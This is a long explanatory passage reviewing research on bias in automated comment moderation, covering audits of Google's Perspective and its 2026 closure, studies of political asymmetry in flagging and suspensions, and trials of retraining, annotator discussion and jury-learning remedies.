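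News programmes test moderation services differently because their language is mostly formal and they constantly name groups. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) collected 51 transcripts from February 2019, 17 each from PBS NewsHour, MSNBC's The Rachel Maddow Show and Fox News's Hannity. A student marked passages that seemed especially civil or uncivil. Two others then rated each of 219 longer extracts, some chosen at random, on scales such as polite to rude. The table gives the averages.

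| Programme | Human rating of incivility (1 to 10) | Perspective score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hannity | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| The Rachel Maddow Show | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| PBS NewsHour | 3.87 | 0.17 |

People thought PBS was the most civil of the three, but Perspective scored it as slightly less civil than MSNBC, partly because Perspective missed sarcasm. An MSNBC extract that mocked the president for proposing fireworks on the Fourth of July got 7.63 from the raters and 0.10 from Perspective.

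News vocabulary also raised scores. Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes into five harmless sentences, such as "They whispered [word] to themselves". "Gay", "Muslim", "women", "killed" and "shooting" each raised at least one sentence's score to 0.5 or more, although Jigsaw had already tried to correct how the model scored identity terms. Another 325 inoffensive words, including "Democrats", "Republicans", "voters" and "baby", never raised a sentence to 0.5 but had unusually high average scores.

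For most of those 325 words, the effect would be too small to matter to a moderator. Ordinary words scored 0.09 on average, and a word counted as unusually high if it scored more than about 0.02 above that. Such differences can distort a comparison of whole programmes without causing any comment to be flagged. Only one of the extracts that people had rated as civil or borderline scored above 0.5. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using Perspective to rank news sources than against using it to select comments for review.

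The human ratings have weaknesses too. All the raters were undergraduates at one university, and they may have recognised the programmes and let their politics affect their answers. The researchers deliberately included many uncivil passages, particularly from Hannity, so the averages do not describe the programmes as a whole.

### What outsiders could measure but not explain

David Hartmann and a largely different team later reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers tested Perspective in 83 of the papers and used it as a tool in 140, to study online discussion, filter training data or evaluate language models. The other 18 were critiques. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders could repeatedly measure Perspective's biases but could not trace their causes.

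Jigsaw published part of the labelling scheme for Perspective, but did not say who the annotators were or fully explain how they worked and where the texts came from. When a researcher finds that Perspective gives high scores to tweets in African American English, there are several possible causes. The annotators may have misread the dialect, the instructions may have encouraged them to, or the training data may have contained too few harmless examples. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but the researcher cannot tell from the scores alone which one is responsible.

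Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a version number or a full record of changes. New slurs and coded expressions were a good reason to update it, but the updates made results from different years hard to compare. Pozzobon and colleagues, whose work the review describes, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to test language models. About 10,000 openings that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 changed in the other direction, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49 per cent although the text had not changed. They also rescored a benchmark of 37 language models and got a different ranking.

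Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. A commenter could write two polite paragraphs about a new bicycle lane and then abuse cyclists without affecting the score.

Perspective's errors also affect language models, because developers have used it both to filter training data and to grade models' answers. Suppose a company trains a model only on web pages that Perspective does not flag. If Perspective flags 30 per cent of harmless pages about gay life and 5 per cent of harmless pages about gardening, the model has less ordinary writing about gay people to learn from. The company then uses Perspective to grade the model's answers. A harmless answer about a gay couple may also get a high toxicity score, so a model that avoids the subject looks safer than one that discusses it normally. The grading cannot reveal that the filter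 wrongly removed harmless pages, because both steps rely on the same mistaken scores.

Parts of this loop are well documented. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training data with Perspective, and the review found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models or the prompts for testing them. The size of the resulting bias is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues based their account on how researchers used the tool and did not measure how much bias each step adds.

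Jigsaw published Perspective's training data, descriptions of the model and its own evaluations of bias, which gave critics far more to work with than its competitors did. The criticism of Perspective therefore doesn't establish that it was worse than its rivals. In the 2025 audit's direct comparison of the five services, Perspective had the lowest false positive rates on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, but it also missed the most hate on ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames.

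### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. Five years later, Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* set 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw's stated reasons are advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and its own move to new challenges. The notice does not mention bias or researchers' criticism. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

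Without Perspective, websites lose a free tool that worked in 18 languages. The loss is harder to remedy for researchers, because nobody outside Google will be able to repeat a measurement or check an old result. The 2026 review team has saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive identifies the texts but does not include them, and some may since have disappeared from the platforms where people posted them.

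An archive contains no scores for new sentences. Next year, a researcher will be able to compare how Perspective treated "cyclists" and "immigrants" in the same sentence only if someone has already submitted both versions. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines, which would allow such tests to continue and might explain some of the biases.

### From toxicity scores to language models

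Some sites are replacing Perspective with general-purpose language models. On a support page of Discourse, which makes software for online forums, one user asked whether to switch to such a model after Perspective's closure and was told yes. Another complained that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough for their community and was advised to try a newer version. These two exchanges show that the option is in use, but not how many sites have chosen it or how well it works.

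The alternatives that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed also have problems. Detoxify, a free, downloadable classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. According to its documentation, it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it has a fixed list of 13 categories, and the company can change the underlying model without renaming it. A website that adopts the service could therefore face the same unexplained shifts in scores that Perspective's users did.

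Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable language models for moderation, let a website write its own policy in the prompt. This suits unfair generalisations better than a fixed toxicity score. A newspaper could specify that remarks about cyclists and party supporters count as unfair generalisations, and that quoting a stereotype to reject it does not. But the newspaper's staff would then decide what is unfair, and a small change to the prompt could change which comments they publish. An auditor would need the exact prompt as well as the model.

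In 2020, when platforms were quickly adopting automated moderation during the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that it should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In the EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) no longer treat it as temporary. In a second article three days later, they call for accountability to keep pace with automation, and begin with leaked Meta documents about errors by the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content.

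Those errors came from older systems with a different task, so they are a reason to demand audits of the new models but don't show that the models make the same mistakes. In September 2026 tests, Wang and Song found that group names in short, harmless sentences had little effect on current language models. Sarcasm, in-jokes and remarks about "that lot" are harder, and a site could test its new model on its own comments to see whether it handles them any better than Perspective did.

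## Observational studies of political speech: are some viewpoints flagged more often?

The audits described so far mostly compared ethnic, religious and sexual groups, but a classifier of unfair generalisations would also affect political argument. People who accuse moderation systems of political bias often treat three separate claims as one, but each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
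|---|---|---|
| Classifiers protect some political groups more than others. | A filter holds back "Liberals are dishonest" but publishes "Conservatives are dishonest". | Scores for identical sentences that differ only in the group named |
| Classifiers flag one side's speakers more. | Conservatives lose more comments than liberals who are equally rude. | Removal rates for equally bad comments by each side |
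| Classifiers flag political positions because they mention identity groups. | A filter holds back "We should admit fewer immigrants" but publishes "We should issue fewer work visas". | Scores for the same position with and without the group's name |

A classifier can flag one side's comments more often even if it treats insults to all parties alike. Suppose it raises the score of every comment that contains the word "immigrants". It would then flag more comments from whichever side used that word more. A count of deleted comments would show a political gap without showing that the word caused it.

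### How often people generalise about parties

Peters and Ojea Quintana measured how common generics about political groups are on Twitter. In March 2023, they collected English tweets from random times in 2022 that contained words such as "liberals", "women" or "Asians". They set some aside for training and dropped those about more than one kind of group, leaving 1,071,265 tweets. They then trained DistilBERT on 8,000 labelled examples to recognise generics, including ungrammatical ones such as "Asian people: Smart as hell". The model classified 90 per cent of test examples correctly, but its F1 score of 0.72 means it made a fair number of mistakes on the generics themselves.

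The researchers had predicted that most of the tweets would contain a generic, but only 22.4 per cent did. A second program classified each tweet as negative, neutral or positive. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's counts.

| Tweets about | Number | Contain a generic | Negative, among those with a generic | Negative with a generic, among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political groups | 684,526 | 21.2% | 80.5% | 17.0% |
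| Ethnic groups | 211,344 | 29.8% | 72.7% | 21.7% |
| Gender groups | 175,395 | 18.2% | 50.1% | 9.1% |

In Peters and Ojea Quintana's sample, a tweet about an ethnic group was more likely to be negative and contain a generic than a tweet about a political group. They conclude that negative tweets with generics are more common about political groups, but this is true only of the totals, because the sample contains three times as many political tweets. They suggest that weaker social norms against political hostility explain why generics about parties are so often negative. A negative tweet does not necessarily attack the group, however, since a complaint that employers underpay women also sounds negative.

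Across all groups, 74 per cent of tweets with generics were negative, compared with 62 per cent of those without. Tweets with generics also received more likes and retweets, but the difference was tiny. A randomly chosen tweet with a generic would have more likes than a randomly chosen tweet without one 50.7 per cent of the time, and more retweets 51.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Among tweets with generics, those about political groups had the most retweets and those about gender groups had the most likes.

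The study covers only tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them, and Peters and Ojea Quintana acknowledge that Twitter may have deleted more of the hostile tweets about ethnic groups. They also did not compare generics about the left with generics about the right, or record the tweeters' politics. On their figures, a filter that flagged every negative tweet with a generic, regardless of the group it was about, would flag 17 per cent of the tweets about political groups, 22 per cent of those about ethnic groups and 9 per cent of those about gender groups.

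### Insults to Democrats and Republicans

Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, tested whether OpenAI's moderation system protected one party more than the other. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, published the report. Rozado combined 356 unflattering adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences, inserted each group's name into every one, and in January 2023 recorded the system's hate scores.

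The system gave higher average scores to insults about liberals than to the same insults about conservatives, and to insults about Democrats than to those about Republicans. Rozado tested six pairs of opposing political terms, including "leftists" and "rightists", and the left-wing term ranked higher in every pair. The results were similar with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives.

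Scores depended on the word used for a group as well as the group's political side. For example, "right-wing people" ranked above "leftists" and "Democrats". Among the four party terms, the name accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in scores, and the adjectives and templates accounted for the rest. But even a small average gap can affect whether a sentence is flagged if it scores close to a site's threshold.

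Rozado thinks the system mostly favoured groups that the left regards as vulnerable, but names several exceptions. The system gave little protection to old people, poor people or those with little education. The gap between the parties doesn't fit the pattern either, since few people consider Democrats a disadvantaged group. The policy behind a classifier can't easily explain that gap. A rule that protects religions but not parties would justify scoring an insult to Muslims higher than the same insult to Republicans, but it would treat Republicans and Democrats alike.

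The test has weaknesses. Few people write sentences as bare as "Republicans are dishonest", and Rozado did not ask anyone which of the sentences were hateful. The charts present average scores as the likelihood of flagging, but two groups can have different averages even if all their sentences fall on the same side of the threshold.

Rozado did not establish what caused the gap, but the training data may have contributed. A paper by OpenAI's developers, quoted in the British opinion magazine UnHerd (2022), says they added artificial training sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" to correct errors, with demographic groups or random objects as the subject. The groups they chose could have affected how the system scored very similar sentences in Rozado's test.

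Later tests show how much such results depend on the system. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a study in which Neil Fasching and his colleague Lelkes gave identical hate speech to seven systems, including OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4o and Perspective. Some systems flagged content that others accepted, and these inconsistencies were larger for some demographic groups than for others.

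Those systems are now old too. Wang and Song's test of current models used HateCheck, whose seven groups do not include political parties. Rozado's result is therefore good evidence of unequal treatment by one system in January 2023, but weak evidence about the services websites use today.

### Why one side can lose more comments under a neutral rule

Rozado varied the target of an insult, not its author. To find out whether moderation treats speakers unequally, researchers have to decide what equal treatment means. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, compare two definitions. The simpler one, independence, requires the same removal rate for both sides:

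P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

The other, separation, requires equal rates only for comments that are alike in every respect that could justify removal, such as hate speech. These features are written as J:

P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

The difference matters whenever one side breaks the rules more often. Suppose supporters of Party A and Party B each post 10,000 comments, and a filter removes 60 per cent of rule-breaking comments. The table compares two explanations for Party B's higher removal rate.

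| | Party A | Party B, if its supporters break the rules more | Party B, if the filter is stricter with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that break the rules | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Removed correctly | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| Acceptable comments | 9,800 | 9,500 | 9,800 |
| Removed by mistake | 98 (1%) | 95 (1%) | 274 (2.8%) |
| Total removed | 218 | 395 | 394 |

The filter removes almost the same number of comments from Party B's supporters in both cases, nearly twice as many as from Party A's. In the first case, its error rates are the same for both parties. In the second, it wrongly removes almost three times as many acceptable comments from Party B's supporters. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the two cases apart.

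In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) compared snapshots from January and June 2018 of 84,068 comments under 258 YouTube videos, and treated comments that had disappeared by June as moderated. Under right-leaning videos, 4.20 per cent of comments had disappeared, compared with 2.35 per cent under left-leaning ones.

They then matched each comment with two similar ones under videos of the opposite leaning. They measured similarity by estimating how likely a comment with the same features was to appear under a right-leaning video. The features included swearwords and other kinds of vocabulary, the video's views, likes and dislikes, whether fact-checkers had judged the video false, and how politically extreme its channel was. After matching, the removal rates were 2.52 per cent for right-leaning videos and 2.51 per cent for left-leaning ones. Comments under videos from extreme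 channels were still about 50 per cent more likely to be removed than those under videos from moderate channels, and more of YouTube's extreme channels leaned right.

This is good evidence that the raw gap did not come from a general bias against right-leaning videos, but it leaves other possibilities open. Political leaning here refers to the video's channel, so a comment from a liberal insulting conservatives under a conservative video counted on the right-leaning side.

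Jiang and colleagues also could not tell whether YouTube, the channel's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. They simulated commenters deleting up to half of the missing comments, and still found no left–right gap. Deletion by channel owners is a more serious problem, because owners may target people who disagree with them. The University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* points out that major platforms give users control over the comments on their own content, with almost no oversight. If left-wing and right-wing owners each deleted their opponents' comments, the overall rates could match even though both had discriminated.

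The choice of features is also debatable. Jiang and colleagues matched comments on words for foreign countries, American places and public officials, because these words helped to predict which comments disappeared. The words were more common under right-leaning videos, so if YouTube had removed some comments just for mentioning Mexico, matching on country names would have hidden the resulting gap between left- and right-leaning videos. The study therefore does not test whether YouTube removed comments more often when they mentioned topics that conservatives discuss more.

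### Suspensions, misinformation and incivility

The gap was larger on Twitter after the 2020 US presidential election. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the Trump group and 4.5 per cent of the Biden group.

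The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Critics could object that fact-checkers lean left, so the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the same 60 news sites, and the difference remained (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*). Seven other datasets, including data from 16 countries, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

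Mosleh and colleagues argue that a neutral policy against misinformation could have produced unequal suspensions, so the inequality alone is not evidence of bias. They do not claim to have shown that Twitter was unbiased, and they add that the same reasoning would apply if liberals had shared more misinformation.

The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that misinformation is itself a disputed category. *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship*, published by Tech Policy Press, replies that conservatives shared more low-quality information even when Republicans decided what was low quality. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes instead of fact-checkers. In this system, X's users judge posts, and a note needs support from people with diverse views. Among the posts these users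 flagged as misleading, 2.3 times as many came from Republicans as from Democrats.

All this evidence concerns misinformation, and a group that shares more of it need not make more unfair generalisations. Someone can share a false story without generalising about anyone, or call progressives naive without sharing a link. In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages by members of Congress. A standard classifier rated the messages liberals shared as more toxic than those conservatives shared. If those ratings were right, a rule against toxicity might affect liberals more.

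That is doubtful, because the classifier was apparently Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues list an earlier version of the study among those that used it. They also report that Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin (2025), in *Incivility or Invalidity?*, compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in congressional tweets. The F1 score was never above 0.33 at any threshold they tried. A tool would get that score if it caught a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were correct, or if it caught all of them but only a fifth of its flags were correct.

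Part of the failure comes from using a toxicity score to measure political incivility, since a remark that treats opponents as illegitimate might be uncivil in this sense without being rude. The result means that a difference in Perspective scores is weak evidence that one party's politicians, or the people who share their messages, are less civil. It does not show that Perspective favours a party, since the scores could be equally inaccurate for both.

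Where platforms rely on user reports, the two sides may also report different things. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* includes a survey of 3,057 Americans about what they would mute, block or unfollow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they would block people for false, nasty, racist or sexist content, while Republicans were more likely to object to "woke" content. If people report posts for the same reasons they block accounts, moderators will receive more complaints about some kinds of speech than others before any classifier scores the posts.

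### Positions that name a group

The claim about political positions has the least direct evidence. To test it, researchers would need to separate the effect of a position from the effect of the words that express it.

| | Names the group | Does not name the group |
|---|---|---|
| Wants more immigration | "We should admit more immigrants." | "We should issue more work visas." |
| Wants less immigration | "We should admit fewer immigrants." | "We should issue fewer work visas." |

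If both sentences with "immigrants" score higher than both without it, the classifier penalises the word. If both sentences in the bottom row score higher than both in the top row, it penalises the position expressed. If only "We should admit fewer immigrants" scores high, it penalises the combination of the word and the position.

The 2025 audit by Hartmann's team makes the first result plausible for older classifiers, because some groups' names raised the scores of harmless sentences. In a debate about gay marriage, this would affect both sides, but one side more if it named gay people more often. Dhara and Sheth report that their classifier's 118 false positives included political comments without harassment, but they don't say how many. The example they print is a sarcastic comment that Hillary Clinton "sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". It mocks a politician rather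 than taking a position on immigration or gender, so it is weak evidence for this claim.

A classifier of unfair generalisations could flag one side more often even if it made no mistakes. Suppose a reader who wants less immigration writes, "Immigrants push down wages", and one who wants more replies, "Immigrants create jobs". Both generalise, but immigrants are much more likely to object to the first. Annotators answering the UCC's questions would therefore tend to label the first comment unfair but not the second. In a debate about rent control, the other political side could be flagged more often, because "Landlords exploit their tenants" would annoy landlords and "Landlords provide homes" would not. This effect comes from the label's definition, so retraining a classifier to ignore group names would not remove it.

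### Language models as political labellers

If a newspaper replaces an older classifier with a language model, the model's political leanings could affect how it labels comments. In early 2023, Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires, and its answers were classified as left-leaning on 14 of them. These answers do not necessarily mean that the model would label comments in a partisan way.

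Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025), in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, found little connection between a persona's political position and how a model judged content. They had the model IDEFICS-3 adopt 60 personas from the four corners of a chart of economic and social views, then judge 1,000 memes from each of two datasets. On the first dataset, the average kappa for agreement was 0.863 between personas from the same corner and 0.851 between personas from different corners. On the second, the figures were 0.817 and 0.806.

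The researchers then chose 40 economically left-wing or right-wing personas and stated their politics in the prompt. This made little difference on the first dataset. On the second, agreement (kappa) was 0.859 among right-wing personas and 0.849 among left-wing ones, but 0.807 between the two groups.

A broader study by the same team, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), found clearer political differences. It tested six models on text as well as memes. The personas hardly changed overall accuracy, but those with some ideologies labelled content as harmful more readily than others. Personas with similar politics agreed with each other more than with their opponents, particularly in larger models. On political material, personas tended to defend their own side and play down harm involving opposing views.

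The results may differ because the first study used one fairly small model and did not focus on political targets. In both studies, the models were told to play a character, an instruction a newspaper would have no reason to give. The studies therefore show that a prompt can introduce a political slant without lowering overall accuracy, but not which way a model leans without such an instruction.

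Training can also introduce a slant. Civelli and colleagues cite research by Shangbin Feng and others, who trained models further on political text and found that this affected how the models treated different identity groups. Rozado made an OpenAI model give consistently right-leaning answers to political questions for less than $300 in computing costs.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) found a pattern in one language model's internal activity that separated Republican from Democratic text with an AUC of 0.945. Strengthening or removing this pattern changed what the model wrote. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models given partisan personas became more polarised about which persuasive messages they endorsed. A model that can recognise a Republican comment could label it differently, but neither study tested this, since neither asked models to label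 hate speech or generalisations.

### Two complaints and a way to test them

People who believe that moderation suppresses conservative views can point to Rozado's matched sentences, where differences in behaviour cannot explain the gap. They can also argue that the studies of YouTube and Twitter assume the rules themselves are neutral, which is the point in dispute. UnHerd's article argues that the definition of hate has often served to censor opinions, and even facts, that conflict with progressive ideology. If so, matching comments to control for hate speech would make a biased rule look fair. Annotators who misjudge what Republicans find offensive, as many did in the study by Weerasooriya and colleagues, could add to the problem.

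Those who think moderation protects minorities too little can point to the implied hate that every service in the 2025 audit often missed. They can also argue that equal removal rates would be unfair when behaviour differs. In the example where Party B's supporters break the rules more often, a site could equalise the totals only by leaving more of their abuse online or removing more of Party A's comments. Hellman's account of discrimination also provides a reason to treat an insult to a persecuted minority as worse than the same insult to a large political party.

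Both complaints can be justified at once, because a classifier that relies on group names could hold back "We should admit fewer immigrants" and publish a sneer about "that lot". Removal rates alone, whether equal or unequal, do not show whether a classifier is biased. Distrust of Rozado's politics does not explain why identical insults received different scores.

A controlled study could separate the explanations. Researchers would take real comments that generalise about one political group, such as "Progressives always overreact", and write versions about conservatives, immigrants and cyclists, leaving out any that no longer make sense. Equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning annotators, including members of each group named, would judge whether the comments were unfair. Each annotator would see only one version of each comment, so they could not adjust their answers to look consistent.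 With 500 acceptable comments about each group and a false positive rate of about 20 per cent, the margin of error on the gap between two groups would be about 5 percentage points.

If annotators on both political sides found a comment equally unfair whether it was about progressives or conservatives, but the classifier scored one version higher, the classifier would be treating the groups unequally. If the annotators also judged that version more harshly, the classifier might have learned the difference from people like them, and the argument would be about whether their judgment was right.

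Testing how speakers are treated would also require unaltered comments from people whose politics the researchers know, including comments that moderators have removed. Outsiders usually cannot see removed comments, so Jiang and colleagues ask platforms to preserve them. Researchers could then have the same annotators judge the removed and published comments without knowing who wrote them, and check whether equally unfair comments from each side were equally likely to stay online.

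## Trials of remedies: retraining models, changing the labelling, using language models

The right remedy for a bias depends on its source. A model may have learned to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse, annotators may have made careless mistakes, or reasonable readers may disagree about a comment. A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### Retraining a biased model

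When Dixon and colleagues added harmless mentions of identity terms to their training data, about 70 per cent of the classifier's bias remained. Surana instead kept the same comments and changed how much each one counted during training. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all comments, so a model loses little by getting a small group wrong. Reweighting gives more weight to rare kinds of comment, where a kind is a combination of the group mentioned and the label, such as harmless comments about Muslims:

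weight = N ÷ (G × n)

N is the number of training comments, G is the number of kinds, and n is the number of comments of the kind in question. Suppose 10,000 comments fall into four kinds. If 9,000 are harmless and mention no group, each gets a weight of 0.28. If 50 are harmless and mention immigrants, each gets a weight of 50, the maximum that Surana allowed. A mistake on one of these 50 then counts as much in training as 180 equally bad mistakes on the 9,000.

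After each batch, the second method, robust training (group distributionally robust optimisation), gives more weight to the kinds of comment on which the model is currently doing worst.

Surana trained the same small model, DistilBERT, in all three ways. BPSN AUC measures how well a model ranks harmless comments about a group below toxic comments about other things. Both new methods improved it for all eight groups tested, and reweighting improved it more for seven of them. The table compares ordinary training with reweighting. The error gap is the difference in error rate, at a threshold of 0.5, between comments that mention the group and comments that mention no group.

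| Group mentioned | BPSN AUC | Error gap (percentage points) | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.78 → 0.88 | 19.9 → 21.7 | 0.077 → 0.232 |
| Black people | 0.76 → 0.82 | 16.7 → 22.8 | 0.085 → 0.230 |
| Gay people | 0.80 → 0.92 | 16.5 → 12.6 | 0.087 → 0.153 |
| Muslims | 0.82 → 0.91 | 9.3 → 6.9 | 0.061 → 0.092 |
| Christians | 0.91 → 0.97 | 3.8 → 1.7 | 0.032 → 0.049 |

Ranking improved for every group, yet the error gap grew for comments about white and black people. Both can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a site's decision depends on which side of the threshold a score falls. In the earlier example with eight invented comments, "My immigrant neighbours run the bakery" scored 0.70 and an unfair remark about landlords scored 0.60. If retraining raised the landlord remark to 0.95 and left the other scores unchanged, BPSN AUC would rise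 from 0.50 to 1.00, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still hold back the bakery comment.

Reweighting also pushed scores towards the extremes. The average score of harmless comments about white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5 to 10.4 per cent, apparently from one comment to 19. The score for "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A newspaper that deleted only comments scoring above 0.9 would therefore wrongly delete more harmless comments about white people after the retraining than before. The model also became worse at ranking toxic comments about white people above harmless comments that mention no group, and its BNSP AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

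The last column of the table concerns calibration. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic, whichever group they mention. Surana sorted predictions into 15 bands and measured the mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy in each band. The calibration gap is a group's average mismatch minus the average for comments that mention no group. Reweighting widened the gap for all eight groups. Robust training nearly closed it, but only by making the scores unreliable for all comments, including those that mention no group, for which the average mismatch rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

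The gaps under ordinary training are probably somewhat exaggerated, because chance alone creates some mismatch in a small sample, and each group has only 83 to 566 test comments, compared with 18,217 that mention no group. But chance does not easily explain why the gaps grew, because Surana tested every version on the same comments.

Two remedies applied after training also had limited success. Choosing a separate threshold for each group reduced the error gap for white people by only 0.2 points and increased it for Muslims by 1.9. Abstention, which sends the comments with the least confident predictions to a moderator, worked better overall. When the ordinary model sent 30 per cent of comments to a moderator, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35 to 0.75 per cent. The error gap almost vanished for comments about women but was still 11.4 points for comments about white people, because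 the model's wrong predictions about them often had high confidence. With robust training, the error rate rose as more comments went to a moderator, because the model's confidence no longer indicated whether its predictions were right.

Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two in practice. The trial used one small model, so a larger one might behave differently. All these methods also depend on the labels being right. If annotators have misread harmless remarks about immigrants as sneers, those remarks become rare "toxic" examples, and reweighting could give them up to 50 times as much weight in training.

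### Letting annotators discuss the labels

In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), a team that included three researchers from Google's Jigsaw, tried to get better labels by replacing anonymous crowdworkers with a small group who talked to each other. The group labelled 11,973 news comments for reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, moral outrage and alienation. Alienation, the closest of the six to unfair generalisation, covers language that treats an opposing person or group as less human, inferior or outside the norms of society.

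The researchers hired two groups of four people through a staffing agency to work 17 hours a week for ten weeks. In three training sessions, each group labelled examples separately, compared answers and argued about the definitions, which the researchers revised in response. After that the definitions stayed fixed, but each group still met a researcher every week to discuss difficult comments. The annotators had to label at least 30 comments an hour, which allowed up to two minutes per comment, while the UCC's annotators spent 12 to 13 seconds.

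Before this, the researchers had run two pilots with 40 crowdworkers each. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first pilot. They then refined the definitions, and alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second. In the final project it ranged from 0.44 to 0.63. Alpha for alienation was 0.54, compared with 0.31 in an earlier crowdsourcing job that used a fixed template and no discussion.

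Discussion probably accounts for some of the higher agreement, but the comparison was not controlled. The researchers used the pilots to choose six attributes from more than 20, so the three ranges may not cover the same attributes. They also used a classifier to select comments likely to show the attributes, and alpha tends to rise when a label is less rare, as the earlier calculation showed. The annotators had more time, training and pay than crowdworkers usually get.

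Even if discussion caused the whole increase, higher agreement does not necessarily mean better labels. Discussion removes noise when it corrects someone's misunderstanding of the question, but some disagreements end because the group adopts a convention or its most confident member wins the argument. If three of four annotators persuade the fourth that "Progressives always overreact" is fair comment, alpha rises, but the labels no longer show that a reader might find the comment unfair.

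This is a serious risk in such a small pool. All seven annotators who answered a survey lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. Six described themselves as liberal and one preferred not to say, although the paper's discussion of its limitations mentions only one annotator left of centre. One wrote that it was very difficult to stay unbiased about far-right politics, and another struggled with comments about Canada because they lacked background knowledge. A team like this could agree closely about a comment on conservatives in a Canadian newspaper and still misjudge how conservatives would take it.

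Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha does not measure the quality of the labels. One check would be to give both groups the same comments. If members agreed much more within their group than across groups, the groups had probably developed separate conventions. Annotators could also discuss only training examples and then work alone. Röttger's experiment suggests that this can be enough, since detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement.

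Discussion is also expensive. Eight people at 15 dollars an hour for that many hours cost about 20,000 dollars, or 1.70 dollars per comment, before raises and bonuses. In *Towards Model-Based Data Acquisition for Subjective Multi-Task NLP Problems*, Kanclerz, Bielaniewicz and colleagues (2023) tested a way to save annotators' time on datasets including the UCC. They trained a model on a first batch of labels to predict, for each question about each comment, whether at least a set share of people (10 to 25 per cent in their tests) would answer yes. If the predicted share is lower, the system records a "no" for everyone, and annotators answer only the remaining questions. On the UCC, this saved up to 41 per cent of the work.

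Kanclerz and colleagues put the cost of labelling a corpus like the UCC at 219,000 dollars, but their own figures, 1.8 million answers at 1.2 cents each, come to about 22,000. The method may also skip many worthwhile questions. Their measure of net benefit, the share of work saved minus the share of worthwhile questions wrongly skipped, was at most 0.14 on the UCC. If that figure and the 41 per cent of work saved come from the same setting, the model skipped about 27 per cent of the questions worth asking. They warn that losing even a few examples of a rare label could do significant damage. For unfair generalisation, the method could turn a divided vote into a unanimous "no", making real disagreement harder to see.

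### Predicting individual annotators

A different approach is to keep the annotators' disagreements and decide later whose answers should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each annotator in a toxicity dataset would rate a comment from 0 to 4, using the text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belonged to. A moderator then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury by gender, race and politics. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. In the trial, a result of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counted as toxic.

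On new comments, the model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. A version given the annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which fits the earlier evidence that people vary widely within demographic groups. The ordinary classifier's average error was highest for Black annotators, at 1.12, and the new model reduced this to 0.65.

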